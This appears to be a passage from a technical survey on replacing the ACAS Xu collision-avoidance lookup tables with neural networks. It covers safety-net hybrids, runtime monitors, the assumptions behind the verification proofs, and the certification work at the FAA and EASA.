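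Several failures may require different actions in the same cell, so the method must also find changes that work for all of them together. The repair changes only the selected cells. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, though it may not find a repair. They tested it successfully on cruise control, a docking task and a simulated car.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) also supports local changes. In its tests, where new obstacles appeared one after another, local repair restored safety in every configuration, while retraining the whole controller often failed to do so.

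Neither method has a published result on ACAS Xu. The rounded networks that Bak and Tran analysed would meet ReachECO's basic requirement, since they give one advisory for each cell of a grid. But the 45 networks have about 66 billion cells in total, and a repair would have to hold for every encounter that passes through the cells it changes.

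## Pairing a network with a table or a rule

A hybrid design overrides a network's errors in flight instead of changing the network to reduce them, as a repair does. Before the system flies, engineers compare the network with the table over the whole domain and store the table's entry wherever the two disagree or a solver can't prove that they agree. They call this store a safety net. In flight, conventional code checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds no entry for the current state.

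### A store of exceptions

Take an invented table with six ranges and two advisories, and a poor network that advises a turn below 2,500 ft and COC above:

| Range | Table | Network | Stored entry | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | Turn | Turn | – | Turn |
| 2,000 ft | Turn | Turn | – | Turn |
| 3,000 ft | Turn | COC | Turn | Turn |
| 4,000 ft | Turn | COC | Turn | Turn |
| 5,000 ft | COC | COC | – | COC |
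| 6,000 ft | COC | COC | – | COC |

A network that switched at 3,500 ft would need one stored entry, and one that always advised COC would need four. The hybrid would give the same advice in each case, so the network's accuracy affects only the size of the store. If the network takes P bytes and is right in a share a of the N states, and each stored entry takes e bytes, then

$$\text{size} = P + (1-a)\,N\,e$$

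Suppose the table has a million states with three inputs each, and the network takes 50 kilobytes. An entry needs four bytes for each input and one byte for the advisory, so e is 13.

| States the network gets right | Stored entries | Network and store |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 1,350 kB |
| 97% | 30,000 | 440 kB |
| 99% | 10,000 | 180 kB |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 63 kB |

A list of all million advisories in a fixed order doesn't have to repeat the inputs, so at three bits per advisory it would take only 375 kilobytes. A stored exception takes 104 bits. Even if the network itself took no space, the list would be smaller unless the network were right in more than about 97 per cent of states.

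### Checking 304,000 boxes

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, applied this design to the horizontal tables of ACAS Xu. They trained networks on the entire table and measured agreement on the same entries, so they welcomed overfitting. A network with the same layers as the prototypes chose the table's advisory in 95.4 per cent of states, and one whose layers narrow towards the output did so in 95.8 per cent.

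Agreement was lower at short range, where the decisions are harder. Beyond 10,000 ft the table advises COC in 95 per cent of states, but below 5,000 ft it does so in only 15 per cent. The costs at short range can jump from 0 to 15,000, and after a turn advisory the cost of COC has an extra step of 4,000. Small networks copy such steps poorly. (Costs of this size also show that the later tables use a scale on which a score could exceed property 1's threshold of 1,500.)

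To cover the space between grid points, Damour and colleagues divided the domain into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. A box b passes if

$$\text{decisions}_{\text{network}}(b) \subseteq \text{decisions}_{\text{table}}(b)$$

The left side contains every advisory the network can give anywhere in the box, and the right side contains the advisories the table gives at the box's corners. The safety net takes over in every box that fails.

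With tau at zero, the ownship at 438 ft/s and the intruder at 414 ft/s, there were 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a tool that propagates linear bounds through a network, checked them in about 15 minutes. It can prove that a box passes but not that it fails, so two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, checked the boxes it left unproven. That took another 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network. Most of the difficult boxes were in areas where the system orders a turn.

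The group fixed the speeds because the table mostly gives similar advice to slower aircraft. Letting both speeds vary would produce 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many, and the exact solvers would need at least eight months at the same pace. Fixing the speeds matters because the collisions that Bak and Tran traced at equal altitude all involved an ownship flying at 140 ft/s or less, far from the speeds checked here.

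Each failed box takes 24 bytes, which hold the coordinates of two opposite corners but not the table's entries for the box. For the published prototype networks, the failed boxes took up 974 kilobytes. That is about 40,600 boxes, or 13 per cent of the total, though some of these failures may come from changes to the table since 2016. The retrained networks had far fewer failed boxes. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center returned to the design in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, which gives 162 and 39 kilobytes for the retrained networks, or about 2.2 and 0.5 per cent of the boxes. The running text of the 2021 article gives only about 4 kilobytes for each.

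Christensen and colleagues also give sizes of 122 and 218 megabytes for the networks themselves, which seem far too high. A network with the prototypes' layers takes 53 kilobytes, so 122 megabytes would hold about 2,300 of them. The 2021 article gives 150 megabytes for the prototype networks, which Katz and colleagues put at less than 3. Pagetti (2023), who co-wrote the article, later gave 3 megabytes. If the sizes of the retrained networks are overstated by the same factor of about fifty, those networks needed only a few megabytes.

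### Boxes and grid points

Christensen and colleagues run the network at every grid point instead of using a solver, and store each mismatch. They round the aircraft's state to the nearest grid point before consulting either the stored mismatches or the network.

The two guarantees cover different faults. Suppose a better network for the toy table switches at 4,300 ft, so it agrees with the table at all six ranges, but it wrongly advises COC in a narrow band around 2,400 ft. Checking the grid points doesn't reveal this fault. With rounding the fault is harmless, because the system rounds 2,400 to 2,000 and the network never receives an input in that band. The box check finds the fault, because the table advises a turn at both 2,000 and 3,000 ft, and the system then uses the safety net for the whole box.

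The box check is more lenient between 4,000 and 5,000 ft, where the corners have different advisories, so the network may switch anywhere between them. At 4,400 ft it advises COC, although the nearest entry is a turn. The check can even miss an error at a grid point. If a table gave COC at 4,000 ft and a turn at the grid points on either side, a network that advised a turn throughout would pass, because each box has a turn at one corner.

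Damour and colleagues claim that their system's outputs are exactly the same as the table's. That holds in the 87 per cent of boxes where the table gives a single advisory. In the rest, the network's advisory is guaranteed only to match the table's advisory at one of the box's corners.

Rounding gives exact agreement everywhere if the original system also uses the nearest entry, as Boniol and colleagues say ACAS Xu does. But Christensen and colleagues say the original implementations interpolate between the scores, in which case rounding changes the system's behaviour. The change could be noticeable on their HorizontalCAS grid, where neighbouring angles are 9 degrees apart. Rounding can make an intruder 20,000 ft away appear nearly 1,600 ft to the side of its true position.

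Exact agreement also removes one reason for using a network. Julian and colleagues thought their networks avoided some collisions because the networks' advice changed more smoothly than the table's. A hybrid that rounds its inputs and corrects every mismatch cannot do better than a table used with the same rounding.

### The argument for certification

Damour and colleagues consider the ten properties from *Reluplex* too weak a basis for certification, partly because nobody had linked them explicitly to the ACAS Xu standard. They instead use the decisions in the table, which is part of that standard, as the requirements. The hybrid should meet these requirements everywhere if the network matches the table in every box outside the safety net and the hybrid uses the table's entries inside it.

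They set this out as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to the evidence for it. Theirs has 120 elements and includes defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. One defeater is that an approved table may not be enough to validate a network built from it, because nobody can trace how the network reaches its decisions. To address this, they compared the hybrid with the real tables in simulated encounters.

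Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, developed the argument into patterns for a planned industry standard on machine learning in aviation. They warned that they were interpreting a draft of the standard and that parts of the argument might have to change. According to Christensen and colleagues, neither this work nor the 2021 study provided enough detail for others to reproduce the system.

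### Open-source safety nets

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues released safety nets for all 40 HorizontalCAS networks and all nine VerticalCAS networks. To choose the networks, they trained five networks for each combination of three activation functions, four depths, five widths and two kinds of training target.

Plain ReLUs left the fewest errors to store, although studies of other tasks often favour LeakyReLU, which lets a small part of each negative input through. Three to five hidden layers worked best. Widening the layers beyond 50 to 100 neurons brought little improvement and made results vary more between training runs.

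The choice of training target mattered most for small networks. A network can be trained on all the scores, or on a target of 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the others, which is called one-hot encoding. The group found that one-hot encoding cut the share of stored states by at least a factor of ten on small VerticalCAS networks. Damour and colleagues had found that networks trained on the scores agreed with the table more often, but they had tried one-hot encoding on only one network shape, which may explain the difference.

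The table shows the final systems. The last two rows are calculated from the number of states. (A mebibyte, or MiB, is about 5 per cent more than a megabyte.)

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 3 of 100 neurons | 5 of 100 neurons |
| States in all tables | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
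| Store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Full tables of scores | 41 MiB | 1,250 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories | 0.8 MiB | 17 MiB |

Both systems run quickly enough to produce an advisory within the one second available. On a workstation processor, HorizontalCAS took 20 microseconds on average and VerticalCAS took 46.

Christensen and colleagues attribute many of the errors in HorizontalCAS to the jump between −180 and 180 degrees, and suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which don't jump. This could also help with the sudden change of advice that Bak and Tran found in one collision. The evidence that the jump causes the errors is mixed. The study reports that VerticalCAS, which has no angles, typically left a much smaller share of its states to the store than HorizontalCAS did, but left six times as large a share in the final systems.

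The study describes the savings as almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS. These figures compare the safety nets with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS Xu, whose tables are much larger than those of the other two systems. The safety nets are smaller than the full scores in their own tables by a factor of about 9 for HorizontalCAS and 6 for VerticalCAS. A plain list of advisories would be smaller than the safety net by a factor of 6 for HorizontalCAS and 13 for VerticalCAS.

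Much of this is due to the file format. For VerticalCAS, the search tree that holds the stored entries uses about 280 bytes per entry. Christensen and colleagues calculate that a simple binary format would need 17 bytes, which would shrink the whole system to an estimated 20 MiB. Numbering the states instead of storing their coordinates would take 26 bits per entry, including the advisory, and bring the total to about 4 MiB, well below the 17 MiB of the plain list. No change to the store can make the HorizontalCAS system smaller than its list, because the networks alone take up four times as much space as the list.

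### What the network adds

If the table is the specification and an exact copy fits in a few megabytes, the network looks unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues' decision diagrams take up at most 2.8 megabytes each. They estimate that a network with its safety net takes up 65 megabytes or more per table, based on a thesis by Clavière that fixed one of the inputs.

In the network's favour, it can return a score for every advisory, which the diagrams can't do and which the system needs when there are several intruders. But the 2026 safety nets give up this advantage, because their networks learn only which advisory is best. The costs in the 2021 design aren't fully protected either, since its check covers only the choice of advisory for a single intruder. With invented costs for two intruders, a network can pass that check and still choose wrongly:

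| | Cost of left | Cost of right | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, first intruder | 4 | 6 | Left |
| Table, second intruder | 9 | 5 | Right |
| Table, total | 13 | 11 | Right |
| Network, first intruder | 2 | 6 | Left |
| Network, second intruder | 8 | 6 | Right |
| Network, total | 10 | 12 | Left |

The network agrees with the table about each intruder, so the store has no entry for either, but the network's advice for the two together turns the aircraft the wrong way. A stricter safety net could also store every state in which any of the network's costs differs from the table's by more than a limit ε. With n intruders, each total would then be off by at most nε, and the hybrid would choose correctly whenever the table's best total was better than the next best by more than 2nε. The store would be larger, but neither study reports by how much.

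A finer table might favour a decision diagram over a network paired with a store of its errors. Halving the grid spacing in five inputs produces 32 times as many states. The network doesn't have to grow, but if it stays the same, its errors cover the same share of the domain, so the store grows by a factor of about 32. Most of a decision diagram's tests are at the borders between advisories, which have one dimension fewer than the domain, so the diagram might grow by a factor of only about 16.

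Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid over the standard's full operating range would have about 1.2 billion states per network. Even if the networks were right for 99.65 per cent of those states, the exceptions for 40 networks would take up about 3.5 gigabytes in the simple binary format. The flight computer they cite has only 512 megabytes available, so the design would need more accurate networks or a much more compact way to store the exceptions.

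The hybrid can also be justified as a research exercise. Pagetti (2022) calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" for a certification strategy, a "surrogate model with golden truth". Engineers can test every step of the certification argument because they know the right answer for every state. This reliance on known answers limits how far the method applies to other networks, since a network that finds runways in camera images has no table of correct answers to fall back on.

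### Rules that override the network

A safety net also reproduces any mistakes in its table, so perfect agreement with the table doesn't prove that the aircraft can't collide. The HorizontalCAS version sets both aircraft's speeds to 200 ft/s, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove their own HorizontalCAS networks safe when the speeds were equal.

A monitor that checks each advisory against a rule based on the aircraft's motion can catch errors that the network and the table share. It replaces any advisory that could make an NMAC unavoidable if followed. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives the geometric conditions under which ACAS X advice is safe for a precisely defined model of the aircraft. A monitor could use such conditions as its rule.

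In the earlier VerticalCAS example, a climb avoids a level intruder at the same altitude if it starts six seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, but not if it starts five seconds before. If the network advises COC at six seconds, the monitor has to order a climb or a descent immediately.

The example assumes that the pilot responds at once. With a delay of five seconds, the monitor would have to act when 11 seconds remain. Allowing for slower pilots and less predictable intruders makes the rule safer, but the monitor then overrides good advice more often and issues more nuisance alerts. Using the table instead avoids this problem because its designers have already weighed alerts against collisions.

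*Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks* (Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues) builds a controller that selects from a dictionary of sequences of control actions. The proofs guarantee safety indefinitely, as long as the model's assumptions hold. The controller can change its priorities during operation, and a network could in principle supply those priorities without being able to choose an unsafe action. *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance* pairs a route planner in an autonomous research vehicle with a formally verified fallback controller.

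A monitor for ACAS Xu would also affect later decisions. If the monitor orders a strong left turn while the software still records COC as the previous advisory, the software will use the wrong one of the 45 networks for the next decision. If the monitor orders a manoeuvre that isn't one of the five advisories, none of the networks was trained to choose the advisory that follows it.

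## From a network proof to safe airspace and certification

Two aircraft could still collide even if engineers had proved everything they wanted to about a collision avoidance network, or had paired it with a safety net that corrects every mismatch with the table. These proofs rest on assumptions about the computer, the table, the sensors, the pilot and the other aircraft, so a regulator has to judge those assumptions as well as the network.

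### From exact arithmetic to the flight computer

Because of rounding, a property proved for real numbers may fail on the flight computer, but an ordinary programming mistake could do more damage. A verifier checks a file of weights, while the aircraft runs compiled code that also rescales the inputs, selects one of the 45 networks and picks an advisory from the scores. If a programmer mixed up costs and rewards, the code would pick the prototype networks' worst advisory every time, even though every proof about the weights would still be true.

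If the system rounds its inputs to a grid, engineers can rule out such mistakes by running the finished program on every possible input. At the average speeds that Christensen and colleagues measured, one workstation processor could check all 38.6 million states of their two safety-net systems in about half an hour. Boniol and colleagues found that networks ran about 325 times slower on a small board than on a desktop computer, and at that pace the same check would take about a week. Checking the full operating range of ACAS Xu, with an estimated 1.2 billion states for each of 40 networks, would take ten years on one board, so engineers would have to split the work among many identical boards.

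### From the network to the table and its model

A safety net can guarantee that the network gives the table's advice at every grid point, but sources disagree about what ACAS X does between those points. Sydney Katz and colleagues, including Kochenderfer, agree with Christensen and colleagues that it interpolates between the surrounding entries. If so, the decision diagrams also differ slightly from the system in the standard. The networks would lose one of their advantages, because an interpolating table, like a smooth network, changes its advice where the scores imply it should.

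The table in turn depends on the Markov decision process behind it. It minimises average cost in that model, which does not guarantee that it prevents every collision. Sydney Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified table that can advise a climb, a descent or nothing. In some states where a collision is imminent, the table advises nothing because neither manoeuvre would help and an alert has a cost. In others, both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, and the table gives no alert until it is clearer whether the intruder will end up above or below. A property that required an alert in these states would fail on a table that works as its designers intended.

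The model also simplifies how pilots respond. The response delay follows a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of doing so in each second, however long the advisory has been showing. If that chance were one in five, pilots would respond in the fifth second on average, but 11 per cent would still not have responded after ten seconds. Because the chance is constant, the table does not need an extra input for the age of the advisory. Real pilots may behave differently, for example by responding more quickly to a second advisory than to the first.

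### From the model to real traffic

Simulations of the table depend on encounter models, which for ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. When air traffic controllers are talking to both aircraft, their instructions affect both flight paths, so the models generate the two paths together. For aircraft avoiding each other by sight, the models generate each path separately.

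The results apply to real airspace only if future traffic resembles the traffic in the model. For new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, there may be too little data, and developers then have to rely on expert judgement. This matters for the prototype networks because the collisions Bak and Tran found mostly involve a slow ownship and a fast intruder, and few such encounters would appear in radar data from before drones were common.

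### Sensors and tracking

The closed-loop proofs mostly assume that the system knows exactly where the intruder is. A real system usually sends a radio signal to the intruder's transponder and works out the range from the time the reply takes. The reply gives the altitude in rounded steps. The direction is harder to estimate, and its errors persist from one second to the next, so averaging several measurements doesn't remove them. Many aircraft also broadcast their satellite-derived position over ADS-B, but ACAS X has to check a broadcast against a transponder reply before using it to avoid a collision. Gliders and ultralights may have no transponder, in which case the system needs radar or cameras.

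ACAS X handles these errors by averaging the scores over several guesses at the true state, a method called QMDP. The designers computed the score table as if the state would always be known exactly, so the scores don't include the benefit of actions that would make the next measurement more informative.

Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove HorizontalCAS safe when they accounted for sensor error. A tracker fault, such as combining measurements of two aircraft into one track, could also make the system unsafe even if the network were perfect.

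### Pilots and autopilots

Proofs about aircraft motion also assume that the aircraft follows the advisories. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. Under current pilot procedures, the advisory takes priority over the controller's instruction.

Christensen and colleagues assume a pilot who first judges whether an advisory is safe to carry out. This delays the response, and the VerticalCAS proof failed with delayed responses until Julian and Kochenderfer limited reversals. An autopilot would respond faster, but on an unmanned aircraft it may also have to return to the original route without causing another conflict. Sydney Katz and colleagues list this as ongoing work.

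### Several intruders and coordination

The earlier example with two intruders added their costs, but Sydney Katz and colleagues describe a different rule. For each advisory, the system takes the highest cost over all intruders, then chooses the advisory for which that cost is lowest.

Suppose, with invented scores where lower is better, that turning left scores 4 for the first intruder and 7 for the second, while turning right scores 6 and 5. The worst scores are 7 for left and 6 for right, so the system turns right. If a network outputs 8 instead of 6 for turning right with the first intruder, the worst score for right becomes 8 and the system turns left, even though the network still ranks the two advisories correctly for each intruder.

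Even with exact costs, the rule may lead the system to advise no manoeuvre when two intruders are equally close on either side, because turning left and turning right can look equally bad.

When both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, they have to choose compatible manoeuvres. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Turn Left". For climbs and descents, the message is simple to choose because the aircraft should go in opposite directions. For turns, it depends on the encounter. Aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, for example both to their own right, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. ACAS Xu chooses the message using a second table, computed in a similar way to the first.

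The receiving aircraft obeys by adding a large penalty to every forbidden advisory. It may then have to use its second choice, which the single large network of Julian and colleagues reproduced much less reliably than the first. Most of the properties and all the safety nets described earlier concern only the first choice. The networks of Christensen and colleagues are particularly unsuited to supplying a second choice, because they learned only which advisory is best.

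None of the closed-loop proofs covers coordination, and the intruder in them usually flies straight.

### Turning and climbing together

The standard ACAS Xu can advise a turn, a climb or descent, or both at once, but the closed-loop studies analysed turns and vertical manoeuvres separately.

Separate proofs for horizontal and vertical maneuvers don't amount to a proof of the combined system. The horizontal proofs assume that tau falls by one second every second or stays at zero. If the ownship climbs while it turns, tau can jump, for example from 40 seconds to 10. The next decision would then come from a different network, in a situation that the horizontal proofs don't cover. The vertical proofs have the same problem when a turn changes the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

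### The research systems and the standard

Christensen and colleagues compared the open-source systems with the published standards. The table shows part of their comparison for turns, along with the figures given earlier for the prototype networks.

| | HorizontalCAS | Prototype networks | ACAS Xu standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Up to 56,000 ft | Up to 60,760 ft | Up to about 85,000 ft for head-on traffic |
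| Ownship speed | 200 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,013 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 200 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,013 ft/s |
| Turn advisories | Weak or strong, left or right | Weak or strong, left or right | Left or right towards a target direction |
| Climbs and descents | None | None | Combined with turns |
| States per network | 53,792 | About 2.7 million in the early table | About 1.2 billion (estimate) |

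In the last row, the ACAS Xu figure is about four orders of magnitude larger than the HorizontalCAS figure. The 1.2 billion is the size of a hypothetical grid, about as fine as HorizontalCAS's, that covers the standard's full range of speeds and distances. The later tables that Boniol and colleagues compressed have about 9 million states for each previous advisory and value of tau, 167 times the HorizontalCAS figure. The gap is smaller for VerticalCAS, which has about 4 million states compared with an estimated 130 million for ACAS Xa.

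The fixed speeds also make the encounters easier. Two HorizontalCAS aircraft flying head-on approach each other at 400 ft/s and take 140 seconds to close a gap of 56,000 ft. At the standard's highest closing speed of 1,200 knots, two aircraft close a gap of 85,000 ft in 42 seconds. A safety proof at the lower speed therefore leaves out the encounters with the least time to react.

The prototype networks cover a much wider range of speeds, so in that respect they are closer to the standard. But their advisories are also turns at a fixed rate, whereas the standard's advisories give a direction to turn towards. A proof that assumes a turn of 3 degrees per second would have to be redone for an aircraft that stops turning when it reaches the advised direction.

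### How regulators accepted a table

Regulators have already accepted ACAS Xa, a collision avoidance system whose logic is a list of optimised numbers. It has gone further through the approval process than ACAS Xu, and most of the published detail is about Xa.

For 15 months, its developers repeatedly ran the logic on encounters drawn from the encounter models, measured NMACs, unnecessary alerts and reversals, and then adjusted the logic by hand or with an optimiser. Estimating a one-in-a-billion failure probability by random sampling takes billions of encounters. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws dangerous encounters more often and gives each one less weight, so if a type of encounter is drawn a hundred times too often, each one counts as a hundredth of an encounter. Stress testing looks for failures directly, either by trying extreme speeds and accelerations or with the adaptive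 search described earlier.

Two major flight tests of ACAS Xa followed, with 279 scripted encounters, far too few to measure safety. At 15 NMACs per 100,000 encounters, similar to the table's rate in the compression studies, 279 encounters would average 0.04 NMACs. The developers used the flights to check the simulator, get feedback from pilots and find performance problems. In a later evaluation, ACAS Xa flew around the United States for nine months in ordinary traffic, which led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracker.

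Formal analysis played a smaller part. Jeannin and colleagues checked a development version of the ACAS X tables against their conditions for safe vertical advice and found conflicts in some states. The developers could still change the tables at that point, so the final version may not have these conflicts. Sydney Katz and colleagues give formal methods little space in their account of validation and don't list a proof of safety among the steps to approval.

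A regulator could hardly require such a proof, because no system prevents every collision. According to simulations that Sydney Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS reduces the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it and about 62 if both have it and follow its advice. Large airliners have had to carry TCAS for decades, even though about an eighth of the risk remains when only one aircraft has it. ICAO accepts the risk ratio as a safety measure, and developers have to balance reducing it against avoiding unnecessary alerts. By that measure, a few collisions found in a formal analysis would not disqualify a network. Engineers would have to show how likely those collisions are and how the network compares with the table.

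Committees of regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions then agreed on the standard, which includes the logic as computer code. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, turned it into an order that specifies what manufacturers' equipment must do. Each manufacturer also needs approval to install the equipment on a particular type of aircraft.

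Monitoring continues after that. Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours and fly more than 75 million hours a year, so collisions are almost nine years apart on average. That is too rare to show quickly whether a change was safe, so regulators and researchers look for signs of trouble in the reports that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast whenever they issue an advisory.

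### What regulators ask of learned systems

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats ACAS X as an early example of machine learning, describing its logic as risk models "developed through machine learning". That is a loose description, because the designers specified the aircraft's behaviour and the penalties, and dynamic programming computed the logic table from them, without training on examples. An engineer can recompute any entry in the table from these inputs, but can't explain a network's weights this way.

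Conventional aviation certification assumes that the designer can explain every part of a design. The FAA acknowledges in the roadmap that this assumption doesn't extend easily to AI and that the industry lacks a method for showing that AI is safe. The agency proposes to keep existing safety rules where they work, start with low-risk uses and hold the designer responsible for the system's behaviour. It also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The ACAS Xu networks are learned AI, so a proof about them stays valid until someone changes the weights.

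The FAA's roadmap contains no detailed list of tests for a network. Unmanned Airspace reported that the agency planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI early and discuss a route to certification. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, still recommends developing new standards and certification processes for AI.

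In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, which covers Level 1, where AI assists a person, and Level 2, where a person and an AI system work together. In June 2026, it released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, or "advanced automation", where the person may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). A network that only advises a pilot might fit Level 1 or 2, but an unmanned aircraft that carries out its own advisories would probably belong to Level 3.

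These concept papers are guidance. EASA began turning them into regulation in November 2025 with a general proposal linked to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, as Avionics and Testing Innovations reported. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

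Industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE. The committee, known as G-34 in America and WG-114 in Europe, began work in 2019. Its main document, ARP6983 or ED-324, covers the development of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE opened a draft for comments in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then aimed to publish the document in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A companion document on use cases is due in June 2027. The certification argument that Gabreau and colleagues built for ACAS Xu follows an early draft, so they can't yet check it against the final text.

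### Which requirements the ACAS Xu work helps to meet

Christensen and colleagues matched their safety nets to the objectives in Issue 02. Labels beginning with LM concern the trained model, and those beginning with IMP concern the version that runs on the aircraft. The last column adds the main gap in each case.

| Requirement | Objectives | What a safety net provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
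| Limits on errors with new inputs | LM-04, LM-14 | No errors at any grid point | Errors from rounding the true state |
| Verification against requirements | LM-10, IMP-11 | Agreement with every table entry | Mistakes in the table |
| Stability | LM-12, IMP-09 | A check of every grid point, including extreme ones | Sudden changes between neighbouring points |
| Robustness in adverse conditions | LM-13, IMP-10 | A check of every state in the permitted range | Sensor faults and states outside the range |
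| Complete verification | LM-16, IMP-12 | A count of every state checked | Parts of the standard that the grid leaves out |

The strongest match is verification against requirements, because the table supplies a correct answer for every state. A full check against the table finds every error at the grid points, so they don't have to be estimated statistically. EASA acknowledges that the usual statistical bounds on a network's errors are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

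Checking each point separately is a weaker match for the stability requirement, because it doesn't establish that a slight change in input will change the output only slightly. A sensor error of a fraction of a degree can move the rounded state to the next grid point and change the advisory. The table may have the same sharp boundary, in which case the safety net copies it correctly. The local robustness proofs of Guy Katz and colleagues address the stability requirement more directly.

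Meeting the objectives for the version on the aircraft also requires evidence from the aircraft's own hardware. Christensen and colleagues measured their systems on a workstation, so someone would have to repeat the full check with the compiled program.

Issue 03 would split the objective on errors with new inputs into an estimate made in advance and a check afterwards. Christensen and colleagues consider this an advantage because a safety net passes the later check by design. But they say the statistical limits are still too loose to meet the requirement for an advance estimate for large networks, so an applicant would have to meet it with another argument or persuade EASA that the full check makes it unnecessary.

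### Whether any certified system uses the networks

No public source reports a certified collision avoidance system that uses the prototype networks or any other network compressed from the ACAS X tables. The standards for ACAS Xa and Xu specify tables. In 2025, Sydney Katz and colleagues, including some developers of ACAS X, mentioned neural network compression only as recent research. Christensen and colleagues described HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS in 2026 as proofs of concept that do not represent a production system.

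Researchers have had more success with less critical functions. Aviation software has five assurance levels, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that machine learning can satisfy existing assurance processes up to level C in selected uses, such as a system that reads runway signs. They say more critical functions need assurance methods designed for AI, and describe a wrong collision advisory as potentially catastrophic.
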